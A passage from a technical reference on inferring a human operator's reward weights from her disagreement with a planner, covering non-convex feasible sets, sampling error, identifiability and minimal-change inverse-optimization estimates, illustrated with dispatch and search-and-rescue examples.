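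The acceptable weightings now form two separate regions, one where the dispatcher cares mostly about site 1 and one where she cares mostly about site 2. The weightings (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8) are both acceptable, but their average, (0.5, 0.5), is not. The cross-entropy method averages its best candidates in every round, so a batch with good candidates in both regions puts the next mean in the gap between them. The search may later drift to one region, but which one depends on the random draw of candidates. If the planner's weights are (1, 1), the weightings (1, ⅓) and (⅓, 1) are equally close to them.

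The same difficulty arises in Amin and Singh's definitions. When an observer sees a complete policy, the rewards that make it optimal form a convex region with flat sides. When the observer sees only a trajectory, a reward is acceptable if it makes some policy that agrees with the trajectory optimal. The acceptable set is then the union of the regions for all possible continuations, and this union can have gaps.

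Holding the continuation fixed would leave out one of the two regions. If the planner's weights were (1.1, 1), its own policy would fit the unit at site 1, and the condition would become w₁ ≥ 3w₂. This would exclude the weights of a dispatcher worried about site 2, even though her proposal was sensible. Asking her where she means to fit the unit would show which region applies, and the condition would again be a half-space.

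### Planning again or reusing stored totals

With a fixed continuation, the planner needs to calculate μ only once for each action, and with two features the boundary is then simple enough to work out by hand. A tree search that adds up rewards can calculate μ by keeping a separate total for each feature instead. If the continuation is re-optimized for every candidate set of weights, μ has to be recalculated each time.

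A practical compromise between the two is to approximate what the 2014 survey calls a convex coverage set, a collection of policies that contains a best one for every possible weighting. An analyst can run the planner at a few well-spaced weightings and store the feature expectations of each continuation it finds after each action. The value of an action at any new weighting is then roughly the highest weighted total among its stored continuations. In the replacement-unit example, two stored continuations recover both regions exactly.

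The stored collection may lack the best continuation for some weightings, so the estimated value of either action can be too low, and the error can favour either one. Planning once more with the final estimate takes little computation and shows whether the person's action still does at least as well as the other under those weights.

### Error in the boundary

The recursion for the search robot averages over every possible position of the target. Larger problems need sampling, which introduces error into d. Simulating each of the robot's two plans 100 times and averaging the results would give standard errors of about 0.05 for the first component of d and 0.06 for the second, treating the expectations as simple frequencies. Shifting each component by one standard error moves the required ratio to as little as 0.53 or as much as 0.83 (this reference's own calculation). That whole range is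 far above the planner's ratio of 0.006, so the disagreement would remain even though its exact boundary would be uncertain.

When two actions lead to similar outcomes, the same amount of error can distort the condition more. Suppose the true d is (0.02, −0.01), which requires a ratio of at least 0.5, and each component of the estimate may be wrong by up to 0.03. The estimate could be (0.05, 0.02), which every non-negative weighting satisfies, or (−0.01, −0.01), which no non-negative weighting satisfies except zero. It could also be (−0.01, 0.02), which replaces the lower limit of 0.5 with an upper limit of 2.

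Much of this error is luck that affects the two actions differently. In the simulations of one action, site 2 happens to break down early, and in the simulations of the other it doesn't. The technique of common random numbers gives both actions the same starting states and the same chance events, so that shared luck cancels in the difference:

Var(Q̂ₕ − Q̂ₚ) = Var(Q̂ₕ) + Var(Q̂ₚ) − 2 Cov(Q̂ₕ, Q̂ₚ),

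where Q̂ is an estimated action value. Suppose that the total reward after each action varies between scenarios with a standard deviation of 100, and that the planner averages 500 scenarios. With separate scenarios, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of 6.3. With shared scenarios and a correlation of 0.9 between the totals, it is 2.0 (this reference's own calculation). A true difference of 5 would be lost in the noise in the first case and fairly clear in the second.

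The dispatch planner, DESPOT, already fixes the chance events of each scenario in advance, so an implementer can use the same set of scenarios for both actions. The implementer should also use that set for every candidate weighting, because otherwise one weighting can score better than another just because its scenarios were easier.

Reusing scenarios also makes the answer look more certain than it is, because every run has the same sampling error and so gives the same boundary to three decimal places. Repeating the entire calculation with fresh scenarios, perhaps 20 times, shows how far the boundary moves. A ratio that stays between 0.6 and 0.75 is a usable result. If the inequality changes direction from one repeat to the next, the disagreement provides no reliable information about the weights at that sample size.

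Repeating the runs with fresh scenarios will not reveal an error that every run shares, such as a planner always searching the dispatcher's proposal less thoroughly than its own recommendation. It helps to search separately from each action with equal effort, and to double the effort for both. If the boundary keeps moving in one direction as the effort grows, it has not settled.

When the planner re-plans for each candidate weighting, it can also explore different branches for two almost identical weightings, which makes the difference between the action values jump. Changing one weight in small steps shows whether this is happening. With stored feature expectations for a single continuation, the difference is linear in that weight and can cross zero at most once. With re-planning, several crossings mean either noise or an acceptable set with real gaps. Changing the scenarios distinguishes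 the two, because only the crossings caused by noise move much.

Kraske and colleagues obtained the weight of 0.680 on site 1 by re-planning with sampled scenarios, but they don't report its spread. A second set of scenarios might have given 0.68 again, or 0.6.

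## Why one action leaves many weightings possible

Even if the planner could compute every action value exactly, one proposal would still fit a wide range of weightings. This ambiguity has several causes, which need different remedies. Some of it shrinks as the person makes more choices, but some remains no matter how many they make.

### Where the freedom comes from

If a person always takes the best action, no set of her choices can reveal the overall scale of her weights, because only their ratios affect how she ranks the actions. The estimate from the dispatch example, rounded to (0.68, 1, 1, 1, 1), leads to the same decisions as (1, 1.47, 1.47, 1.47, 1.47) (this reference's own calculation). Yet the first seems to describe a dispatcher who cares less about site 1, and the second a dispatcher who cares more about everything else. Kraske and colleagues arrive at the first because it is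 closer to the planner's weights, although nothing in the dispatcher's proposal favours it over the second.

After the scale is fixed, for example by making the weights sum to 1, every remaining weighting on the feasible side of the boundary is still possible. Suppose w·d is positive for some weighting w. Changing the weights by a small vector e changes w·d by e·d, which is at most ‖e‖‖d‖ in size. Any change shorter than w·d/‖d‖ therefore keeps w·d positive, so the new weights still favour the person's action. In the two-site example, d = (−2, 4) has length 4.47, and the weights (1, 1) give w·d = 2. Every weighting within 0.44 of (1, 1), in any direction, therefore also favours splitting the repairers (this reference's own calculation).

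The disagreement does not constrain a weight if the two actions have the same value on its feature, because that entry of d is zero and the weight drops out of w·d. This happens in the second search-and-rescue case in the 2024 paper by Kraske and colleagues. The grid has three cells of interest, with weights of 3, 1 and 1, and a target with a weight of 100. The robot's battery holds 12 units. The user wonders why the robot did not visit cell 1, the most valuable of the three, and proposes a path to it. The battery would run out before the robot got there, so Kraske and colleagues evaluate the part of the path the robot could complete. The last row of the table is this reference's own subtraction.

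| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner's policy | 0 | 0.202 | 0.354 | 0.550 |
| User's path | 0 | 0 | 0.684 | 0.241 |
| Feature difference d | 0 | −0.202 | 0.330 | −0.309 |

The battery feature again has zero weight. The condition is 0.330w₃ ≥ 0.202w₂ + 0.309w₄, where w₄ is the weight on the target. If cell 2 and the target keep their weights of 1 and 100, cell 3 needs a weight of at least 94 instead of 1 (this reference's own calculation). The user drew the path for the sake of cell 1, but the weight on cell 1 can be anything. The large weight goes to cell 3 instead, which the shortened path happens to visit.

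Features that always move together cause a different problem. Suppose that every trip by repairer 1 costs 5 in wages and 2 in fuel, and that the planner lists these as separate features. A trip then lowers the reward by 5 times the wage weight plus 2 times the fuel weight. Weights of (1, 1) and (0.6, 2) both make that 7, so no decision about where to send him can separate them. Features that move in exact opposition have the same effect. If the dispatcher divides eight hours of work between two sites, and the features are the hours each site receives, adding 1 to both weights raises the value of every division by 8. Her choice depends only on the difference between the two weights. (Both examples are this reference's own.)

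After a single disagreement, all the features are in this position. Any change to the weights at right angles to d leaves w·d unchanged, and with five weights there are four independent directions for such a change. Further choices in other situations can rule out some of these directions, but a permanent link between features, such as the one between wages and fuel, leaves a direction that no choice can rule out.

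In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) prove that when rewards are weighted sums of features, the squared error in the weights falls roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. Their measure counts error in each direction according to how sharply the fit to the behaviour worsens when the weights move that way, so an error of any size counts as zero if the fit does not worsen at all. The guarantee can therefore hold while the split between wages and fuel remains entirely unknown.

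### An optimal choice still leaves a cone

Assuming that the person's action is the best one available, and not just better than the planner's, still doesn't fix the weights.

Inverse optimization starts from this stronger assumption and looks for objective coefficients that make an observed decision optimal. In the linear case, the possible decisions form a polyhedron, a region with flat sides and corners, and the cost of a decision is a weighted sum of its components. In *Pooled Inverse Optimization*, Ahmadi, Ganjkhanloo and Ghobadi (2026) prove that the cost weights remain undetermined even when the observed decision is optimal.

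They first show that the best decision is almost always a single corner. Two corners can tie only if the cost vector is perpendicular to the line between them. A bounded polyhedron has finitely many corners, so there are finitely many such lines, and a cost vector drawn from a continuous distribution has probability zero of being perpendicular to any of them.

The cost vectors that make a given corner optimal form a cone, which means that adding two of them, or multiplying one by a positive number, gives another. The constraints that meet at the corner generate this cone, and enough of them meet there to give it full dimension. The corner is the only optimum exactly when the cost vector lies strictly inside the cone, where it can change slightly in any direction without changing the decision.

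In the three-action example from the previous section, the weightings for which H = (2, 2) beats both A = (0, 5) and C = (3, 0) also form a cone, bounded by the rays w₁/w₂ = 1.5 and w₁/w₂ = 2. Someone with weights (1.6, 1) and someone with weights (1.9, 1) would both always choose H.

Observing the same decision repeatedly does not narrow the cone of weightings that explain it. Ahmadi and colleagues consider an operator who dispatches the same fleet over the same network every day, and whose decisions are recorded with some noise. Averaging K records improves the estimate of the decision. The expected error is at most 2σ/√K, where σ measures the size of the noise, so a hundred records reduce the bound to a tenth of its value for one. The cone stays the same because it depends only on the corner he chose.

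Ahmadi and colleagues also find an exception when the weights can't be negative, because the part of the cone that remains can then be a single ray. A corresponding case for a disagreement is d = (0, −1), where the person's action gains nothing on feature 1 and loses on feature 2. The only non-negative weighting with a sum of 1 that permits this is (1, 0), and at that weighting the two actions tie. With two or more features, a unique non-negative weighting always involves a tie, because an action that is strictly best at one non-negative weighting is still best at others nearby (this reference's own argument).

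The result depends on corners. Suppose the dispatcher could divide her repairers' time in any proportion, and that the benefits were √x at site 1 and √(1 − x) at site 2, where x is site 1's share (this reference's own example). The best division satisfies x/(1 − x) = (w₁/w₂)², so a split of 80 to 20 would show that her ratio w₁/w₂ is exactly 2, provided she had found the best split precisely. In the actual dispatch problem she has 16 assignments to choose from, and a wide range of ratios leads to each.

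Observing a plan over several steps also leaves many weightings possible. If there are finitely many steps, actions and possible reports, there are finitely many deterministic policies. Mixing these policies produces a polyhedron of achievable feature expectations μ, and the total reward w·μ is linear on it. Barring ties, a person's best plan is a corner of this polyhedron, so even a complete plan for every contingency is optimal for a whole cone of weightings.

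### How much one choice narrows the weights

With two features, the surviving set can be measured as a range of angles. Scale does not matter, so each non-negative weighting is a direction between 0° and 90° from the w₁ axis. The user's path in the first search-and-rescue case requires w₁/w₂ ≥ 0.671, which allows directions up to 56.1°, or 62 per cent of the 90° range. The table applies the same measure to the earlier examples, using this reference's own calculations.

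| Observation | Condition on w₁/w₂ | Directions that survive |
|---|---|---|
| User prefers her path to the robot's policy | at least 0.671 | 62% |
| Dispatcher prefers splitting the repairers | at most 2 | 70% |
| Person prefers H to A | at least 1.5 | 37% |
| H is the best of the three actions | between 1.5 and 2 | 8% |

The percentages depend on how the range of weightings is measured. The search-and-rescue figure is 60 per cent when measured by the marked cell's share of the total weight instead of by angle. Neither figure can be read as a probability without assuming how likely each weighting was beforehand.

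*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) uses a similar measure, testing a dense grid of points on a disk of possible rewards and reporting the fraction that satisfies every constraint. In some task layouts, the optimal behaviour confines the reward to a thin wedge, while in others it leaves a much larger region, typically because the best trajectories have similar features.

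With more features, a counting argument limits how much an analyst can learn from the dispatcher's choices, regardless of the geometry. Five weights have four independent ratios. Suppose the analyst wants to place each ratio in one of ten bins, and all 10,000 combinations of bins are equally likely beforehand. Finding the right combination takes log₂ 10,000 ≈ 13.3 bits of information. A choice among 16 assignments provides at most log₂ 16 = 4 bits, so the analyst needs to observe at least four choices (this reference's own calculation).

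Four is the minimum under ideal conditions, in which all 16 assignments are equally likely each time and every answer divides the remaining possibilities efficiently. An analyst who records only whether the dispatcher prefers one given alternative to the recommendation gets at most 1 bit at a time, and needs at least 14 observations. If she accepts the recommendation nine times in ten and spreads her other choices evenly over the remaining 15 assignments, each observation carries 0.86 bits on average, which raises the minimum to 16. The observations also have to come from different situations, because a consistent dispatcher who faces the same belief twice will make the same choice twice. (These calculations are also this reference's own.)

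### Knowing every choice probability

Much more information would be available if the person's choices varied and the analyst knew how often she took each action. Under noisily rational choice, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(ηQ), where η is a positive number that is larger for someone who picks the better action more reliably. Dividing one probability by another and taking logarithms gives

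ln(P(a)/P(a′)) = η(Q(a) − Q(a′)).

The probabilities thus reveal the differences in value between all the actions, in units set by η.

Suppose that η = 1 and that a person choosing between A, H and C has weights of (1, 0.6). The actions are worth 3, 3.2 and 3 to her, so she chooses H 37.9 per cent of the time and each of the others 31.0 per cent. An analyst who knows these probabilities, but not her weights, can write

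2w₁ − 3w₂ = ln(0.379/0.310) = 0.2 for H against A, and

−w₁ + 2w₂ = 0.2 for H against C.

The only solution is w = (1, 0.6). Observing H once would have given neither equation (this reference's own example).

In practice the analyst has to estimate the probabilities. A thousand choices in this one situation would give standard errors of about 0.33 for w₁ and 0.20 for w₂, because the person is close to indifferent and small errors in the percentages have large effects on the estimated weights. Their ratio would be much more accurate, at 1.67 with a standard error of about 0.04 (this reference's own calculation). The overall size of the weights has no independent meaning here, since doubling the weights and halving η leaves every probability unchanged. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) notes that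 the size of the rewards and the noise level cannot be identified separately, so it sets the noise level to 1 and measures rewards in the resulting units. How to proceed when the person's reliability is unknown is a separate problem.

Economists and machine-learning researchers explain differently why a person's choices vary. In dynamic discrete choice models, each option has an extra value that the person can see and the analyst can't, drawn anew for each choice from a skewed bell curve called the Gumbel distribution. In entropy-regularized inverse reinforcement learning, the person gets a bonus for being unpredictable. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) proves that the two models give identical choice probabilities when their units match, so we can't tell from records of behaviour which explanation is true.

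### Potential shaping

The calculation above assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of two known features. Without features, the reward can be a separate number for every combination of state and action. Even knowing the complete policy exactly does not determine such a reward.

The remaining ambiguity is called potential shaping. Take any bounded function c that assigns a number to each state, and add c(s) − γE[c(s′)] to the reward for acting in state s, where s′ is the state that follows. In effect, the person receives c(s) for being in a state and pays back the discounted value of c for the next one. Over an endless sequence of steps, nearly everything cancels:

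Σ γᵗ(c(sₜ) − γc(sₜ₊₁)) = c(s₀).

The remainder depends only on the starting state, which the person can no longer affect. Every action available there gains the same amount, so their ranking and probabilities stay the same.

*Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) gives a simple example of the ambiguity, in which an agent moves from location A to location B either because it likes B or because it dislikes A. The table illustrates this with numbers calculated for this reference, using γ = 0.8. The first column of rewards describes an agent that likes B, and the other columns add two different potentials to those rewards.

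| Step | Likes B | With c = −5 everywhere | With c = 1 at B, 0 at A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Move from A to B | 0 | −1 | −0.8 |
| Stay in B | 1 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Move from B to A | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The second column of rewards describes an agent that dislikes A. An agent with the rewards in the third column would still go to B and stay, even though its largest reward is for leaving B. Leaving once and coming straight back is worth 5.2 in total, compared with 6 for staying.

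Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, studied the ambiguity for agents whose choices vary, a setting they consider better posed than strict optimality. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) explains that the invariance holds because a potential shifts the scores of all the actions in a state equally. Van der Laan and colleagues also state the converse, that any reward that gives the same choice probabilities must differ from the true one by a shaping term. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour extend the identifiability results from finite tables to general state and action spaces.

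A reward in this family can fit a person's behaviour perfectly without explaining it. For example, if the reward for each action is the logarithm of the probability that she takes it, the model reproduces her behaviour exactly, but only by assuming that she values the actions she tends to take. Van der Laan and colleagues nevertheless use this reward to compare policies. Every reward in the family gives the same difference in value between two policies, so the logarithms are enough for the comparison as long as actions keep the same consequences.

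Something from outside the observed policy has to narrow the family further. Economists often fix the reward of a reference action in every state, such as setting the reward for doing nothing to zero. In the dispatch problem, keeping both repairers in would be the obvious reference action, but setting its reward to zero would be wrong, because a site that has been down for three steps incurs its penalty even when both repairers stay in.

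Observing the same person in an environment where actions have different consequences can also help identify the reward. A shaping term that cancels in one environment will usually not cancel in another. According to *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Cao and colleagues showed that optimal policies from two sufficiently different environments can identify the reward up to a constant.

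### When a list of features is enough

Restricting the reward to a weighted sum of a few features usually removes the shaping ambiguity, because such a sum can rarely imitate a shaping term. An exception occurs when one feature records whether site 1 is working at the start of a step and another records whether it is working at the end. With γ = 0.8, the weights (1, 0) and (0, 0.8) give totals that differ only by whether the site was working at the outset. They therefore always lead to the same decisions, and an observer can learn only the combination 0.8w₁ + w₂ from behaviour (this reference's own example).

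A rank condition covers both this case and the wage-and-fuel case. It uses a matrix with one row for each action other than a chosen baseline, where each row is that action's feature expectations minus the baseline's. The rank of the matrix is the largest number of rows that can be picked so that none is a weighted sum of the others. Known choice probabilities identify k weights only if the rank is k.

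In *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026) state the condition for a game in which one player commits to a policy and the other responds. They point out that the condition must fail when there are at least as many weights as actions. Some non-zero weighting then gives every action the same value, and adding it to the true weights leaves the differences between the actions' values unchanged.

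In the example with A, H and C, the rows (2, −3) and (−1, 2) are independent, so the two equations have a single solution. If C were replaced by (1, 3.5), the second row would be (1, −1.5), half the first, so the second equation would repeat the first. Every weighting with 2w₁ − 3w₂ = 0.2 would then fit (this reference's own calculation). The dispatch problem has 16 actions and five weights, so it passes the counting test with 15 rows. The planner still has to compute the rank, because even 15 rows cannot identify all five weights if two of the columns are proportional.

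Knowing the whole policy also shows what the person would do after each action, which was a difficulty with a single proposal. To get an action's value, Kang takes the next action's value minus the logarithm of its probability, discounts the expectation of that difference, and adds the immediate reward. Substituting this expression for each later value gives w·μ plus a term that depends only on the known probabilities. Each pair of actions therefore gives an equation linear in w (this reference's own deduction). Equations from different beliefs can be rows of the same matrix, so a second situation may supply the independent rows that the first one lacks.

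More data from an uninformative situation does not help. Bergerault and colleagues prove that in some games, no method that only observes responses to a fixed policy can guarantee a good policy for the first player, even with unlimited observations. In their example, rangers watch how poachers respond to one fixed patrol. Two different sets of weights can produce the same responses to that patrol but different responses to a new one.

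When the rank condition fails, the observations still limit the reward to a set of feasible rewards. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (2026) computes this set instead of forcing a single estimate. An analyst who observes only one action has even less information, because that action gives one inequality instead of the equations.

### What one action does establish

That inequality bounds a trade-off, such as the two-to-one limit on how the dispatcher weighs outages at the two sites. If the assumptions hold, further observations can only tighten the bound.

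The bound is easiest to use when the person's action gains on just one feature. In the second search-and-rescue case, only cell 3 gains, so its weight must be at least 0.936 times the weight on the target and at least 0.612 times the weight on cell 2. When two or more features gain, there may be no limit on the ratio between any two weights. With d = (−3, 2, 2), the condition is 3w₁ ≤ 2w₂ + 2w₃, so w₁ can be a thousand times w₂ if w₃ is large enough. The analyst can report only that w₁ is at most a third larger than the average of the other two (this reference's own calculations).

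One action is also enough to predict any later decision that comes out the same under every feasible weighting. Van der Laan and colleagues apply this principle to rewards in general, treating a quantity as identified if it is the same under every compatible reward. This is easy to check when the weights are non-negative, sum to 1, and satisfy a half-space condition. If the continuation is fixed, the difference in value between two new actions is linear in w, so it only needs to be computed at the corners of the feasible set. With five weights, there are at most nine corners (this reference's own count).

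In the two-site example, the feasible set runs from (0, 1) to (⅔, ⅓). Suppose a change to the planner's usual plan for tomorrow would add one hour of outage at site 1 and save three at site 2. The change is worth 3 at the first corner and ⅓ at the second, so the dispatcher should approve it whichever weights in the set are hers. If the change instead adds two hours at site 1 and saves three at site 2, it is worth 3 at the first corner and −⅓ at the second, so her earlier proposal doesn't determine whether she should approve it (this reference's own calculations).

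A planner that must decide despite this ambiguity can compare the worst outcomes. By her own weights, the dispatcher could lose up to ⅓ if the planner makes the second change and up to 3 if it refuses, which favours making the change. This comparison needs a fixed scale, because both losses would be unbounded if the weights could be any size. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) shows the same problem for whole policies, where the worst case diverges for every policy unless the set of rewards is bounded.

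## Choosing one estimate close to the planner's own weights

An explanation for the dispatcher has to describe one weighting, but her proposal doesn't determine which one in the feasible set is hers, so an analyst must choose. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, still count the fact that many rewards fit the same behaviour among the basic problems shared by economics and machine learning. Kraske and colleagues choose the feasible weights nearest to the planner's, which changes the planner's weights as little as possible while still accounting for the disagreement.

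This minimal-change rule comes from inverse optimization. In *Inverse Optimization*, Ahuja and Orlin (2001) take an optimization problem and a proposed solution that may not be optimal, and look for the smallest change in the problem's costs that makes the solution optimal. They prove that if the original problem is a linear program, then finding this change is also a linear program under two common measures of distance. Their earlier working paper, *Inverse Optimization, Part I* (1998), lists a possible application very close to the dispatcher's case. One person combines several objectives into a weighted sum, another proposes a solution, and the task is to find the smallest change in the weights that makes that solution the best. The main difference is that Kraske and colleagues only require the proposal to match one rival.

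*Inverse Optimization* and *Newton-type algorithms for inverse optimization I* (Bérczi, Mendoza-Cadena and Varga, 2023) both trace interest in such problems to papers by Burton and Toint from 1992 and 1994. *Inverse Mixed Integer Optimization* (2025) instead dates the field from Ahuja and Orlin. Burton and Toint studied seismic waves. A geologist starts with rough estimates of how long waves take to cross each patch of ground, then adjusts them to fit the arrival times observed at various stations. Ahuja and Orlin also describe a transport planner who sets road tolls so that drivers choose the routes that are best for the whole network. The planner may want to minimize either the total toll or the largest single toll.

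Keeping toll changes small is worthwhile in itself because drivers pay the tolls. The geologist stays close to the old figures only because they are probably about right. Inferring a dispatcher's weights is like the geologist's problem, since the dispatcher loses nothing by differing from the planner. The rule therefore works well only if the planner's weights are a good first guess at hers.

### The nearest point on the boundary

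Let w₀ be the planner's weights and g the lead of its action over the person's at those weights, so that g = −w₀·d. Suppose g is positive and the continuation is fixed. If the weights change by e, the person's action becomes at least as good as the planner's when e·d ≥ g. Raising the weight on a feature i where her action gains, or lowering it where her action loses, reduces the planner's lead by |dᵢ| per unit of change. We want the smallest change that removes the whole lead, and which change is smallest depends on how we measure its size.

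A unit of change to any weight adds the same amount to the L1 distance, so the distance is smallest when only the weight with the largest |dᵢ| changes, by g/|dᵢ|.

L2 distance is ordinary straight-line distance. The shortest line to the boundary is perpendicular to the boundary and so runs in the direction of d. Each weight therefore changes by gdᵢ/(d₁² + … + dₖ²).

The L∞ distance counts only the largest change, so once one weight has moved, moving the others equally far does not increase the distance. Every weight whose feature differs between the two actions therefore moves by g/(|d₁| + … + |dₖ|), up or down according to the sign of dᵢ.

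Chan, Lee and Terekhov (2015), in *Inverse Optimization*, give the same formulas for a different purpose. They move an observed decision, instead of the weights, to the nearest boundary of the feasible region. They use the distance to measure how well any cost vector could explain the decision.

In the two-site example, w₀ = (3, 1), d = (−2, 4) and g = 2. The L1 answer is (3, 1.5), the L2 answer is (2.8, 1.4), and the L∞ answer is (2.67, 1.33) (this reference's own calculation). If two features tie for the largest |dᵢ|, the L1 distance doesn't give a unique answer, because the change can be divided between them.

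No search is needed as long as the continuation stays fixed. If the planner re-plans for each weighting, the formulas are only approximate. An implementer could then recompute d at the resulting weights and solve again, but repeating this is not guaranteed to converge.

### Four estimates from one path

For the search robot, d = (0.648, −0.435) and the planner's weights are 3 for the marked cell and 500 for the target. The planner's lead is 0.435 × 500 − 0.648 × 3 = 215.6. The marked cell has the larger |dᵢ|, so the L1 rule raises its weight by 215.6/0.648 = 332.6 and keeps the target's weight at 500.

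The L1 distance treats a change of 3 the same for every weight, although it would double the weight on the cell and hardly affect the weight on the target. Ahuja and Orlin allow a separate factor on each change. Setting that factor to 1/w₀ᵢ measures each change as a proportion of the planner's own weight. The L1 rule then changes only the weight with the largest w₀ᵢ|dᵢ|. This value is 1.9 for the cell and 217.5 for the target, so the rule lowers the target's weight by 99.1 per cent and does not change the cell's. The table gives all four estimates, calculated for this reference from the feature expectations and weights in the 2024 paper by Kraske and colleagues.

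| Distance | Weight on the marked cell | Weight on the target |
|---|---|---|
| Planner's own weights | 3 | 500 |
| L1 | 335.6 | 500 |
| L2 | 232.3 | 346.1 |
| L∞ | 202.0 | 301.0 |
| L1 on proportional changes | 3 | 4.5 |

If an explanation used the L1 estimate, the user would read that she values the marked cell about 112 times as highly as the planner does, whereas with the estimate based on proportional changes she would read that she values finding the target less than 1 per cent as highly as the planner does. A rescuer might find the first claim odd but harmless and the second insulting.

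Yet the two explanations describe the same preferences, because the ratio of the weights is 0.671 in all four estimates. Her path is no evidence for one over the other. If we count changes in doublings and halvings, so that raising and lowering a weight are treated alike, multiplying one weight by 112 is exactly as large a change as dividing the other by 112, and so is any mixture of the two (this reference's own calculation).

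The unit of measurement can also change the explanation. Suppose the two-site planner records outages at site 1 in minutes and outages at site 2 in hours. Its weights become (0.05, 1) and d becomes (−120, 4). Site 1 now has the larger |dᵢ|, so the L1 rule lowers its weight to 0.033 a minute, or 2 an hour. The explanation given to the dispatcher would be that she cares less about site 1, whereas with both sites in hours it would be that she cares more about site 2. Measuring changes as proportions avoids this, because a third less per minute is also a third less per hour. However, proportions are a problem for any feature the planner gives zero weight, since every change to that weight is infinitely large as a proportion.

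Programmers may make this choice without noticing. In the 2023 dispatch problem, Kraske and colleagues put the penalties of 250 and 125 into the features and set every weight to 1, so their L1 distance measures proportional changes. If they had put the penalties into the weights, the same distance would have measured changes in penalty points, and the estimate, which lowered site 1's weight to 0.680, might have changed only site 2's weight instead. Suppose the two actions differ more in the expected number of penalties at site 2 than at site 1, but less than twice as much, and that wages and later decisions don't matter. The rule would then have raised the penalty at site 2 from 125 to between 165 and 205 (this reference's own calculation).

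### Negative weights and more than two features

The formulas can make a weight negative. In the second search-and-rescue case, the planner's weights are 3, 1 and 1 for the three cells and 100 for the target, with d = (0, −0.202, 0.330, −0.309) and g = 30.8. The L2 formula lowers the weight on cell 2 from 1 to −24.4, which would mean the user wants the robot to avoid that cell.

If the L2 or L∞ solution would make a weight negative, the analyst stops that weight at zero and increases the other changes until the two actions tie again. With L1, the analyst changes one weight at a time, in order of |dᵢ| from largest to smallest. A weight can fall only to zero, so if the planner's action still leads, the analyst moves on to the next feature. A weight can rise without limit, so the analyst never has to go past the first feature on which the person's action gains. In this reference's own example,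 w₀ = (1, 2, 1) and d = (−5, −3, 2), so the lead is 9. Lowering the first weight to zero removes 5 and lowering the second to about 0.67 removes the other 4, so the explanation has to mention two weights instead of one.

The next table gives the estimates for the second search-and-rescue case after this correction, again calculated for this reference.

| Distance | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Target |
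|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner's own weights | 3 | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| L1 | 3 | 1 | 94.2 | 100 |
| L2 | 3 | 0 | 50.4 | 53.8 |
| L∞ | 3 | 0 | 48.8 | 52.2 |
| L1 on proportional changes | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.41 |

With four features, the four estimates no longer describe the same preferences. Finding the target is worth 33 visits to cell 1 under the L1 estimate, but only about a seventh of a visit under the estimate from proportional changes. The disagreement contains no information about cell 1, so all four estimates leave its weight at 3, but how much a visit matters relative to finding the target also depends on the other weights. Leaving a weight unchanged is therefore less cautious than it looks, since predictions about this trade-off differ here by a factor of more than 200.

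### A lower bound on the difference

The minimal-change rule picks the feasible weights nearest the planner's. If the person's true weights are feasible, they must be at least as far from the planner's weights as the estimate is, so the distance to the estimate is a lower bound on how far she differs from the planner.

The bound applies to every positive multiple of her weights, because multiplying them all by the same positive number keeps them feasible. We therefore don't need to know their scale. The bound requires an exact minimum and the same distance measure on both sides, but a random search may not quite reach the minimum.

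The 1998 working paper suggests a measure that makes the bound easy to interpret. It grades a solution by the smallest percentage such that changing each cost by no more than that percentage could make the solution optimal. For a single disagreement with a fixed continuation, that percentage is

g/(w₀₁|d₁| + … + w₀ₖ|dₖ|),

which always lies between 0 and 100 per cent and never makes a weight negative. It is 20 per cent for the two-site proposal and 98 per cent for the search robot's path (this reference's own derivation and calculation). Anyone whose weights explain the two-site proposal must differ from the planner by at least 20 per cent on at least one weight. For the path, the difference must be at least 98 per cent, which suggests that something other than her weights is behind it.

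The bound applies to the whole weighting, not to each weight separately. In the two-site example, the L1 estimate raises the weight on site 2 from 1 to 1.5. But a dispatcher whose true weights are (2, 1) would also make the proposal, and her weight on site 2 is the same as the planner's. It would be wrong to tell her that she values site 2 at least 50% more than the planner does.

Because the estimate never overstates the distance, it is biased towards the planner's weights. In the two-site example, the dispatcher's ratio w₁/w₂ could be anything from 0 to 2, and every version of the rule returns 2. If a hundred dispatchers each disagree with the planner once, each estimate lies on the boundary of that person's feasible set, on the planner's side, so averaging the estimates keeps the bias and makes the result look more precise.

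### When the rule makes sense

The best argument for the rule is that it is charitable. The dispatcher works for the same company, probably learned the same penalties, and presumably accepts most of the recommendations. If a modest difference in priorities would explain her proposal, it seems unkind to attribute very different priorities to her, and unlikely to be right.

Choosing the weights nearest the planner's assumes that the rescuer resembles the planner. A charitable estimate of her weights can also require less generous assumptions about everything else. Even the nearest weights give her strange priorities, and an analyst can't find a more charitable estimate by changing only the weights.

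L2 is also more stable. A small error in d changes the L2 estimate only slightly, provided that d is not close to zero, but it can change the L1 estimate a lot. For example, with planner's weights of (1, 2), changing the feature difference from (0.50, −0.49) to (0.49, −0.50) moves the L1 estimate from (1.96, 2) to (1, 0.98), while the L2 estimate moves only from (1.49, 1.52) to (1.51, 1.48) (this reference's own calculation). If |dᵢ| is nearly the same for two features, sampling error can determine which of them the L1 explanation mentions.

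The L1 version also keeps explanations short, since it usually changes only one weight. But often several single-weight changes would explain the person's action. Raising the weight on any feature where her action gains will eventually produce a tie, and lowering the weight on a feature where it loses may do so too. The smallest of these changes isn't necessarily to the weight she has misremembered.

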